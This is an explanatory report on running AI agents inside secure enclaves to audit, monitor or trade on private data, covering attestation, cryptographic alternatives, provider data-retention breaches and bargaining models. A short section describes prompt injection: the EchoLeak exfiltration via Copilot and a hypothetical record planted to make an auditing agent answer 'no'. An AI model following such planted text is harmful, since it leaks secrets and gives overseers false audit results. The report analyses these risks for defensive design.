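# Secure enclaves where AI agents inspect private data and release only results: what has to be trusted and how it can be checked

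## How an AI agent can inspect data that its owner will not show

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what goes on inside. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out machines that offer one. Researchers have proposed putting AI agents inside. Two or more parties who do not trust each other send in confidential data, the agents read it, and only the kind of result the parties agreed on beforehand comes out, such as a yes or no, a price or a short report. If this works, it does a job that has so far needed a human intermediary, like an accountant or arbitrator, who sees both sides' papers and keeps them confidential.

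People have long needed to learn facts about data that its owner has good reasons not to show. For example, two banks may want to know whether they have flagged the same kinds of money laundering, though neither is allowed to hand over its list of accounts (Duddu and He, 2026, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*). Audits of AI companies create the same need. From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and 47 co-authors argued that outsiders scrutinize AI systems less rigorously than consumer products or company accounts, and that credible audits need deep access to information companies keep private. Auditors also have information to protect. In a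 recent pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which matters because a company that knows the questions can train for them.

Suppose an AI company keeps 10,000 internal records of what it trains its models on: lists of datasets, samples of text, and logs of training jobs. An outside auditor wants to know every week whether the company used customers' conversations in training. The records are full of trade secrets, and some may contain conversations that customers would not want a stranger to read. If the company answers the question itself, the auditor has to take its word, but letting the auditor read the records means trusting the auditor to keep them secret. Both would accept a reader who goes through all the records, answers yes or no, and forgets the rest. Roy Rinberg's post *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes almost exactly this audit, including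 an output of one bit a week.

### The cryptographic answer and its price

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. The general technique is called secure multi-party computation. Several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs, and each learns only the output. One method splits every number into random-looking shares. Suppose three colleagues want to know their combined salary. Each splits their own salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the combined salary, and nobody has seen anyone else's salary. Multiplying or comparing shared numbers takes more preparation and more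 messages between the parties than adding them, but in principle the method can compute any function that can be written as a fixed sequence of these operations.

A language model is a very large function of that kind. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models under cryptographic protection in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. Some use multi-party computation, others use homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and many combine the two. In all of them, the large matrix multiplications that use most of the resources in an ordinary run need comparatively few. Most of the resources go to the small nonlinear steps in between, such as the softmax function that turns a model's attention scores into weights. Multi-party computation needs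 several rounds of messages for these steps, and homomorphic encryption requires replacing them with polynomials.

The table gives published times for producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the time Das and colleagues project for a model of 70 billion. Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

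| Method (system) | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties plus a helper who prepares keys (SIGMA), preparation not counted | 23–38 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Three parties holding shares (PUMA) | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| Two parties, mixed methods (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query at a time (NEXUS) | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |

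The rows in the table aren't directly comparable. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results rest on the same assumptions. Reported times can differ even for the same system. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, while the 164 seconds in the table exclude processing the prompt.

Newer work is faster, so "minutes per token" no longer holds for every small model. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues reported that Themis, their open-source system, passed an encrypted input of 128 tokens through a model of 8 billion parameters in 366 seconds on one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centers use for AI. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for an input of the same length on the same kind of chip, and 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another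 type.

It is still too slow for the weekly audit. If each of the 10,000 records is about 500 tokens long, reading one takes four passes of 128 tokens, and reading them all takes 40,000 passes, or ten days at 21.6 seconds per pass. More machines would shorten this, but each pass gives only a one-token verdict on one passage, from a small model with no room to reason or look anything up. An agent that thinks a case through writes thousands of tokens, one after another. Since 2024, the largest model that any of the 62 systems has run under standard protection has had 13 billion parameters.

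Besides the problem of speed, 55 of the 62 systems assume that every participant follows the protocol, even if it tries to snoop, which is a lot to assume of a company under audit. In homomorphic encryption as Duddu and He define it, only the party who encrypted the data can decrypt the answer. That suits a customer who wants to hide a question from a rented computer, but in the audit only the company could read the result. Some much faster schemes have a similar problem. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a user's prompt hidden from the server and takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per token on the user's side for a model of 72 billion parameters, not counting material prepared in advance. But the user already knows the data and does part of the computation on it, whereas the auditor wants to learn about data that belongs to someone else.

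### What an enclave is and how outsiders know what runs in it

An enclave lets the model work on decrypted data, which avoids the extra computation needed to work on encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the hardware prevents even the operating system's kernel from accessing the enclave's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that an operator could otherwise use to watch or change a running program. Intel's SGX isolates part of one application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. Large language models also need a GPU, which is a separate chip, so the protection has to cover it too. NVIDIA's H100 can form its own enclave, and the data is then encrypted as it travels there from the enclave on the main processor.

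An auditor in another city cannot see whether the machine has an enclave, let alone what is running in it. Attestation provides this information through a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program running in a genuine enclave. The statement relies on a measurement, which is a cryptographic digest of the program and its settings, taken as the machine starts up. A digest is a short string computed from a file of any length, and changing a single character of the file gives a different string.

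1. The auditor picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave as a challenge.
2. The hardware signs the challenge together with the measurement, using a secret key that it protects. In the notation of Duddu and He, slightly simplified, the attestation is Sign(Hash(code), nonce).
3. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a genuine enclave produced the statement. The nonce shows that the statement is new, since nobody could have recorded it before the auditor picked the number.
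4. The auditor compares the measurement with the expected digest, the one that belongs to the program both sides have read and approved. If the two differ, some other program is running, and everything stops.
5. The company makes the same checks with a challenge of its own. Only then does it release the key that decrypts its data.

For the last step, the enclave needs a way to receive a key without anyone intercepting it. In Rinberg's design, the enclave generates a key pair internally and publishes the public key alongside the attestation. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which a key-management service holds the data key and allows its use only when an enclave with the right attestation requests it.

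Attestation establishes which program is running, but a flawed program with the expected digest still passes. The two sides can read ordinary code before approving it, but an AI agent's program includes a language model, and nobody can tell from the digest how the model will behave on 10,000 unfamiliar records.

Data can also leak from an enclave through a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing or memory access, from which an observer can infer protected data. If the agents spend longer on records that contain conversations, an observer who times them learns something about the records before any answer comes out. Duddu and He exclude side channels from the threats their design defends against. Physical attacks on the chip are another concern.

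### What the agents add, and what can mislead them

An AI agent can read the data, so it could find real conversations even if the names had been changed and the dataset was called "dialogue, version 3". A keyword search inside the enclave would be simpler and would catch a folder named "customer chats", but it would miss those conversations.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, reading data, calling tools or exchanging messages with other agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds that humans intervene little or not at all between the steps. Inside an enclave they can't intervene much, because no human may look at the data. In the audit, an agent might open a list of datasets, find a source it can't identify, search the training logs for it, read a few samples and ask a second agent for an opinion.

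A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting text in the data to change what the model does. Forough and colleagues cite the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. In the audit, the company controls all 10,000 records. It could write into one of them that the legal department has cleared all the dialogue data and that the correct answer is no. Rinberg's design uses a model with published weights so that both sides can examine it, but he points out that this also lets a party try injections on its own copy until one works. The enclave does not prevent this, and its attestation would still be valid if the planted text changed the model's answer.

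### One weekly run

The company and the auditor first draft a plan that lists the inputs, prompts, code and permitted outputs, and both sign it before any data moves. In the prototype that Rinberg released, a plan is an ordered list of steps. Each step is either a prompt for a particular open model or a piece of Python code whose exact text both parties sign. The parties will argue mostly about definitions, such as whether a conversation counts if the customer agreed to its use, or whether a made-up dialogue counts if a model wrote it after reading real ones. If the plan doesn't settle these questions, the agents will, and neither side will know how.

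Next the company publishes a commitment, which is a digest of the 10,000 records. The digest reveals nothing about the records but would expose any later swap. It cannot show that the records were genuine or complete to begin with. The operator starts the enclave, both sides complete the attestation steps, and the company sends the encrypted records and then the key. The program inside the enclave decrypts the records, recomputes the digest and stops if it does not match the commitment.

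The agents then read the records. Their notes, their messages to each other and any quotations from the records stay in the enclave's memory. When they have finished, their conclusion goes to a short piece of ordinary code, the output limit, which releases only "yes" or "no". This limits what one run can reveal, although the total grows over 52 runs a year. The plan must also specify how to handle a crash or an unclear answer, because "no result" would otherwise be a third message. The enclave signs the word it releases, together with the digest of the plan, the commitment and the auditor's nonce for that week, so that nobody can pass off last week's "no" as this week's.

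Finally, the program erases the records, the notes and the data key, and the enclave shuts down. The company still has its own files, and the auditor has one signed word. The parties can rely on the deletion only because they read the program beforehand and saw that it saves nothing elsewhere. The model must also run inside the enclave. If the agents sent the records to a model on a provider's ordinary servers, the parties would have to trust the provider's promise to keep no copy (zero data retention), which the enclave's attestation would not cover.

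Much of this already runs. Rinberg's prototype processes example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, though he says its data is not yet secure because anyone can log in to the demonstration as both parties. The prototype also has not been tested against a determined attacker.

Even with a finished version, the two sides would have to trust three things. The first is the enclave, which means the chip, its maker and the isolation between the data and whoever runs the machine. The second is the agents, which must read carefully, resist planted text and reveal no secrets in their answer. The third is the checking of the result, since the auditor is given no reasons for a "no" and cannot open the records to verify it.

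People disagree about how far to rely on secure enclaves for inspecting private data. Some think a model sealed in an enclave can replace the trusted third party, including for questions that cryptography cannot handle. Others care most that the agent forgets what it saw, because an owner could let it inspect a secret before a sale if it were certain to lose the secret when the deal fell through. Others expect some disclosure to be unavoidable and want every disclosure recorded. Skeptics argue that rivals, especially states, should not base an agreement on a secure enclave.

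## The view that a sealed model can replace the trusted third party

When two companies hire an accountant to examine both sets of books, they rely on the accountant's discretion and judgment. Cryptography can keep the data private, but only for questions that can be written as an exact calculation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable language model can provide both privacy and judgment if it runs under tight enough constraints. The researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, call this setup a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

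They start with Yao's two millionaires, who agree on four things before either enters a number:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt, which asks for the word "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- a constraint on the inputs, which have to be 32-bit integers
- a constraint on the outputs, so that only the words "first" and "second" can leave

A language model is a wasteful way to compare two numbers, as the paper acknowledges, but the same procedure applies to harder questions. Suppose several research groups want to know whether they are working on the same idea without revealing it to each other. Senior researchers used to sort this out among acquaintances, which is difficult in a field growing as fast as machine learning. Under the proposal, each group loads an encrypted list of its projects into an enclave, models inside compare the lists, and the enclave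 releases only a yes or no. Nobody could write a formula for "the same idea", because one group may describe a theorem and another an experiment that tests it.

Shumailov and colleagues describe other cases. A regulator could check whether a business stores customers' passwords unencrypted without learning its trade secrets. A landlord could learn of severe damage to business premises without watching the tenant's camera recordings. Both sides write the instruction in ordinary language, so people who can't program can agree on one.

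### What the seal has to guarantee

Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for a model to replace the trusted third party. First, the model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from the data it reads, so no secret can surface in a later run and the model can't treat a party differently because of an earlier submission. Second, the environment must have explicit information flow control, meaning fixed rules for what may enter and leave, and every party must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it does the task to a standard the parties accept and behaves as they expect.

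They illustrate this with an imaginary machine, an open model built into its own chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. Its memory is erased when the power goes off, and it sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The machine can answer only with a whole number from 1 to 10, so each answer can carry at most about 3.3 bits of information, whatever the model has read and however badly it behaves.

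One objection is that this swaps one trusted party for another. Shumailov and colleagues reply that the trust is of a different kind, because a client of a human intermediary relies on that person's honesty, while users of a sealed model rely on limits built into the machine. The difference is substantial. The parties can make a model forget one client's books before it opens the next client's, and they can test it beforehand on a thousand invented sets of books. They can't do either with a human accountant. The reply works better for discretion than for judgment, because the seal can stop a model from repeating secrets but can't make the one word it is permitted to release correct.

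The authors wrote that all three properties were only partly achievable with the technology they had. The enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so operators needed workarounds such as cutting the power between runs. Full attestation also requires the operator to share all the code it runs, which in practice means using a model with published weights. For proprietary code, the authors suggest having a public model read the private parts and report whether they violate the user's conditions. They call this a "soft guarantee" because it depends on how well the model reads the code.

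### Where cryptography still does better

Secure multi-party computation is meant to compute a function of several parties' inputs correctly while keeping those inputs private. A sealed model is meant to do the same. Cryptographers prove correctness and privacy from assumptions about hard mathematical problems. With a sealed model, correctness depends on how capable the model is, and the privacy of the inputs depends on the environment. Shumailov and colleagues call the sealed model's guarantees "more heuristic and thus weaker".

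They also think part of this weakness is permanent. Human language is imprecise, so a question like "do these projects compete?" may not correspond to any exact function F. Without an F, nobody can prove that an answer is correct. This is a problem for the whole approach, because the questions that need a sealed model are largely the ones whose answers can't be proved. Better models will answer correctly more often, but there will still be no way to prove those answers correct.

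When F is simple, cryptography also takes less computation. Suppose two companies want to count how many customer age ranges they both target. Each writes its ranges as a row of ones and zeros, so [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] means the two youngest of five groups. The first company builds a small circuit that compares the rows position by position and counts the matches. It then encrypts the circuit and its own row. The second company obtains keys for its row through a procedure that hides the row from the first company. It runs the encrypted circuit and gets an encrypted count, which it can read once the first company supplies the decryption key. With five age groups, this takes less computation than running a language model. The circuit grows as the companies add finer age groups and other attributes, while the computation the model needs stays roughly level, so the model eventually becomes the better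 choice.

Shumailov and colleagues tested a model on another problem that cryptography handles well. They generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a proposed coloring used three colors without giving two connected points the same one. The model was right 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the correct colorings, though 83% of all the colorings it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the colorings in the test were correct, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about 73% of the time, twice as often as the model, and its yes answers would have been nearly as reliable as the model's.

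Gemini 1.5 Flash was a light model even in 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current model would do. Models wrote correct code for checking a coloring more often than they gave a correct verdict themselves, and that finding is more likely to hold for newer models. An enclave can run both a model and ordinary code, so in the weekly audit a model could decide which records look like customer conversations, and ordinary code could do the counting and date-matching.

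### The auditor in a box

Rinberg's prototype uses an open-weight model and a signed plan to implement much of this proposal on hardware that anyone can rent. Rinberg assumes that the two parties distrust each other and will cheat if they can, but don't want to be caught. He also assumes that the hardware is secure and that the model classifies faithfully when the data resembles what it was built for.

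His first use for the design is monitoring customers' traffic. An AI company has good reasons to do this, since a customer might assemble a dangerous recipe from twenty questions that each look harmless. But the monitor is a model that compares conversations with a written description. If someone replaces "bioweapon synthesis" with "political affiliation" in that description, the same system does political surveillance, and the customer can't see that anything has changed. Zero data retention prevents this, but it also limits the company to checking one request at a time, so it would miss a recipe spread across twenty questions.

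Rinberg's compromise, which he calls "ZDR-lite", is to keep the conversations but encrypt them with a key that only the enclave holds. When the company wants to search them, its query goes through three stages:

1. An input filter compares the query with the company's published monitoring policy and stops the run if the query falls outside it.
2. The model, a version of Gemma with 31 billion parameters in the example plan, applies the approved query to the conversations.
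3. Ordinary code scans the result for personal details and blocks figures that describe too few people. After a last check against the policy, the company sees the result.

The customer gains a limit on what the company can look for, which a contract alone could not enforce. But the limit holds only if the input filter blocks queries the policy doesn't allow. Deciding whether a vague query falls within the policy takes judgment, and the customer relies on a model for that too. Rinberg also concedes that this is no longer "zero" retention. The encrypted logs exist, and bad security could expose them.

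Rinberg's second use is the recurring audit of an AI company, whose records may be incomplete. If the company runs another training job elsewhere and never submits the logs, the model will truthfully report that it found nothing. Rinberg proposes sending in a human evaluator, in a position similar to that of the tester whom METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already embedded inside Anthropic. The evaluator could look through the company's data and part of its code, decide which questions are worth asking, and turn each into a plan that runs every week. The evaluator would return periodically to check that the plans are still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions. A company that considers an answer wrong could appeal inside the enclave.

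So even this design needs a trusted person. The sealed model does the reading between visits, which exposes the most secrets and which no person could do every week, but someone with broad access still has to establish that the model is reading the right things. Rinberg gives the related example of a capable model that may be unable to tell how a company divides up its computing power because the necessary context never entered the enclave.

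The research organization Forethought has also sketched confidential monitoring and automated negotiation. Negotiation shows why people want an intermediary that knows both sides' secrets. Suppose a seller would accept $80 million for a business and a buyer would pay up to $100 million. Neither can safely reveal their limit, and if both bluff, the deal may collapse. A sealed model that knew both limits could propose $90 million, or report that no price would work if the limits didn't overlap. Restricting what the output reveals is harder here than in an audit, because a price carries more information than a yes or no.

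### What AI providers kept in 2026

Most businesses that send private data to a model today rely on the provider's promise rather than a sealed system. OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. This protection can matter in court. According to the software vendor Axoflow, a US district judge upheld an order in January 2026 for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, stripped of identifying details. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had never stored their data.

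Safety monitoring has made this promise harder to keep. Since June, Anthropic has required business customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported the same rule for Mythos 5. Anthropic later confirmed plans for a softer version, in which customers with zero-retention terms would keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. In August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and which OpenAI says would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. This is close to what Rinberg wants from ZDR-lite, and suggests the problem he describes is real for the largest providers.

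In November, evidence appeared that some providers had broken their promises. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), of the security company Dragos, described planting secrets in about two million prompts and waiting for someone to use them. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Because each secret appeared in only one place, any use of it showed that someone had read that prompt.

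Attackers had been stealing data from inside three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos, posing as a customer, had marked some of the stolen requests for zero data retention. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

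Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, sellers offered the lowest prices and logged what customers sent. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links planted in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In one case The Hacker News described, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent.

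OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many providers, responded on November 22 with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the access points that providers offer for particular models), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and will require validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

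Two days later, the Chinese AI company MiniMax published its own explanation, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them, even for requests with zero retention. It has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders, apart from the opened links.

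These cases show how little a customer can learn from a retention promise. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* defines zero data retention by what OpenRouter itself stores, but a request may pass through several other companies. A customer also cannot observe whether data is deleted. Dragos could catch thieves who used what they stole, but not a provider that kept a copy and never used the bait.

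### Services that offer a seal

Several companies now sell access to models inside enclaves. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise this as their main difference from ordinary providers, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The browser company Brave runs its assistant Leo on NEAR AI's service. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is also already in use, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. On OpenRouter, enclave-based providers still handle no more than 0.5% of roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

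These services offer a version of the attestation steps described earlier, with a customer's encrypted prompt in place of the company's records. Phala intends this as evidence that it keeps its zero-retention policy. The services protect one customer's data from the provider, which is only part of a trusted third party's job. Two companies with a shared question would still need a signed plan and an output limit.

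Used properly, such a seal would have protected against much of what Dragos found, because a thief copying traffic on arrival or a reseller logging it would have collected only encrypted text. Yet Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.

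NEAR AI's case is more troubling for the view that a sealed model can be trusted, because the flaw was inside the enclave. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) discloses that an intruder exploited SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. On November 8 the intruder could have observed requests in progress, including those in confidential mode, without having to defeat the chip's isolation. SGLang has a control route that can turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the administrator's password that is supposed to protect it. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let a request from outside reach the control routes.

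The code was public, and a company called teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it reported that the control routes had no password, but it missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a different weakness in Venice that would let an insider substitute an encryption key and read the model's answers. The software that Phala and NEAR AI build on has had one professional audit, in 2025.

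Because of these failures, two parties who want to replace their accountant have to approve much more than a prompt and an output rule. They also have to approve the program that serves the model, the proxy in front of it and the settings of both, and repeat this after each update.

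## The view that agents which forget make secrets tradable

An inventor looking for an investor has a harder problem than the two companies that share an accountant. The companies only want an answer about their books, but the inventor is trying to sell the secret itself. Economists call this problem Arrow's paradox, after Arrow (1962), who pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers can't tell what an idea is worth to them until they know it, and by then they have it for free.

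A buyer who can't inspect an idea can offer the average value of similar ideas bought in the past, but that price is too low for the owners of the best ones. The law helps a little. A patent protects an idea but also publishes it. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets an inventor sue a thief if the inventor discovers the theft and can prove it.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes an NDA that a machine enforces. Inside an enclave, the seller's AI agent shows the idea to the buyer's AI agent. If the agents agree on a price, the buyer gets the idea and the seller gets the money. If they don't, the enclave deletes everything. The paper's example is John Harrison, an eighteenth-century English clockmaker who built a clock accurate enough for ships to find their longitude. He revealed it to claim a prize, and officials spent decades changing the conditions before he was paid.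 With an enclave, Harrison's agent could have shown the design to the king's agent, and the design and the prize would have changed hands together or not at all.

Parts of this proposal are older. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private contracts on blockchains, offered secure computation as a practical answer to Arrow's paradox. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated a market in which language models bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. The buying agent read each passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the market erased the passages the agent rejected. GPT-4 was about 17% more likely to buy only the passage that answered the question when it could read the passages than when it saw just their titles. But sellers in such a market have to trust its operator to erase the rejected passages,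 and Stephenson and colleagues want the enclave to make that trust unnecessary.

### From no disclosure to a sale

Suppose an idea is worth $10 million if the buyer develops it but only $4 million if the seller develops it alone. Let *a* be the seller's fallback as a fraction of the full value, so *a* is 0.4. Without an enclave, a buyer who has seen the idea can pay a price P and gain $10 million − P, or take the idea without paying and gain the full $10 million. Taking it is better at any price above zero. The same is true for any part of the idea the seller discloses, so the seller discloses nothing. The seller gets $4 million, the buyer gets nothing, and the other $6 million of value is never created.

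This baseline is more pessimistic than real life because it leaves out courts and investors who care about their reputation. Still, a study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver, which Stephenson and colleagues cite, found that many investments never happen because entrepreneurs fear imitation.

With the enclave, the sale goes as follows:

1. Each side decides whether to send an agent. If either refuses, both are back in the baseline.
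2. The seller gives its agent the idea, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
3. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent reveals the idea. The buyer's agent assesses it and either offers a price or leaves.
4. The seller's agent checks the offer and either accepts or leaves.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either leaves, or an agreed time runs out, it deletes the session.

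In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) wrote the release rule as six lines of code that run the negotiation and return the contract if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. With ordinary agents that keep logs, both owners could read every message afterward, even if there was no deal.

To work out the price, Stephenson and colleagues use Nash bargaining, a standard rule from game theory. It picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If the idea is worth V, the seller gets S and the buyer gets B, the agents maximize

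(S − aV) × B, where S + B = V.

The two gains always add up to V − aV, which is 6 in the example. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains half of that sum:

B = (1 − a)V/2 and S = aV + (1 − a)V/2 = (1 + a)V/2.

The seller's share is therefore (1 + a)/2, or 0.7 in the example. The price is 7 and the buyer keeps 3, so each side gains 3 over the baseline. Deletion makes this price possible. If the buyer's agent could leave with the idea after a failed negotiation, the seller would no longer have a fallback worth 4 and could not hold out for 7.

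The seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving facts about the idea without showing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that such a proof covers only what the buyer thinks to ask about. In their example, a buyer wants a forklift. The seller proves that the item can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, and the buyer pays and receives an elephant. The proof was correct, but the buyer didn't ask whether the item needs water or can suffer from emotional neglect. An agent that sees the whole item can tell which questions to ask.

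But an agent in an enclave can only assess what a computer can examine. It can run a program or check a dataset, but nobody could have told from Harrison's drawings how well his clock would keep time on a rolling ship. The proposal fits software, data and formulas better than it fits the clock, which Stephenson and colleagues chose as their example.

### How valuable a secret the enclave can protect

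Stephenson and colleagues allow that enclaves can be broken. They suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that any *k* enclaves together can reconstruct it but fewer than *k* learn nothing. The remaining risk is that *k* providers break into their own enclaves and share the proceeds.

Let *p* be the probability that someone detects any one of these breaches, and let C be the penalty for each provider if the theft comes to light. If each breach is detected or missed independently, all of them go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k, and each provider then gets V/k. Otherwise each loses C. Theft doesn't pay as long as

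(1 − p)^k × V/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C.

Solving for V gives the value of the largest secret that the providers have no reason to steal:

k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C / (1 − p)^k.

With three colluding providers, a detection probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 10, the limit is 3 × 0.488 × 10 / 0.512, or about 28.6. An idea worth 10 is well below that limit.

The main text of *NDAI* gives the same formula, but it doesn't follow from the inequality printed just before it. That inequality uses p^k as the probability of getting caught, which is the probability that all *k* breaches are detected rather than at least one. With the same numbers, it gives a limit of only 0.24. It would also make large conspiracies less likely to be caught than small ones, while the paper's appendix assumes the opposite and uses 1 − (1 − p)^k. The inequality is almost certainly a slip, and the formula is right.

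The limit depends heavily on *p*, as the following values for a penalty of 10 show.

| Probability of detecting a breach | Limit if three providers must collude | Limit if one breach is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The three-provider scheme needs a detection probability of at least 9% to protect the idea worth 10. Stephenson and colleagues assume only 0.5% in their own rough estimate, which has five providers, three of which must collude. They set the penalty for each provider at $7.5 billion, the profit it would lose if customers abandoned its confidential computing service. They also assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, and arrive at a limit of about $1 billion. Without that last assumption, their formula gives about $340 million.

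They do not measure the detection probability. They argue that an attack may leave traces in the chip's low-level code or the machine's logs, but whether it does depends on the attack and on who controls the logs. The three hacked AI providers in the Dragos case had noticed nothing. An inventor can't plant bait in an idea as Dragos did in its prompts, and a company that brings out a similar product can always say that its own engineers thought of it.

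The formula also applies only to thieves who have a business to lose, so it doesn't cover outside hackers, who don't face the provider's penalty. If all the providers use the same make of chip, a hacker with one working attack may be able to open every share, and the protection falls toward the level in the last column of the table. Splitting also works better for storing a secret than for reading it. A language model has to process the whole idea, so either one enclave puts the pieces together, or the enclaves run the model jointly under multi-party computation, which takes seconds to hours per token, as described earlier.

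In the model, the seller discloses only part of an idea worth more than the limit. With a limit of 28.6, the seller of an idea worth 40 would sell 28.6 worth for 20 and keep a remainder worth about 4.6 to them. The total, about 24.6, is more than the 16 they would get from keeping everything, but this assumes that the idea can be divided into pieces that are useful separately.

### When the agents make mistakes

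The buyer's agent should offer 70% of what the idea is worth, but in the model its offer misses that price by a random amount and is as likely to be too high as too low. A budget cap keeps the agent from paying more than the right price for the best idea the buyer could hope to find. The seller's agent protects the seller by rejecting any offer below the right price. It can also err by showing only part of the idea. This makes the deal smaller, but in the model the seller still does better than with no deal.

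Stephenson and colleagues plot the buyer's average profit when the seller's share is 60%. If the best possible idea is worth 10, the buyer profits on average with errors of up to 4 in either direction without a cap, and up to 6 with one. For the 70% share in the example, the same calculation lowers these limits to 3 and about 3.6. The cap helps the buyer less when the seller has a good fallback.

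The paper's more striking result concerns errors of up to twice the price of the best idea. If the best idea is worth 1 and the seller's share is θ, the buyer's average profit is (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive as long as θ is below 6/11, or about 0.55. Stephenson and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that even badly flawed agents can preserve most of the benefit. But the bargaining split makes θ equal to (1 + *a*)/2, so the buyer profits on average only if *a* is below 1/11, which means the seller must be almost unable to use the idea alone. With a fallback of 0.4, a buyer with such an agent would lose money on average and should stay out of the enclave.

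The seller's agent rejects every offer below the right price. Half of all offers fall below it, so half the deals fail even if the errors are tiny. A sensible seller would accept 6.9, since it is much better than a fallback of 4. But if the buyer knows that the seller's agent accepts 6.9, the buyer can tell its own agent to aim lower.

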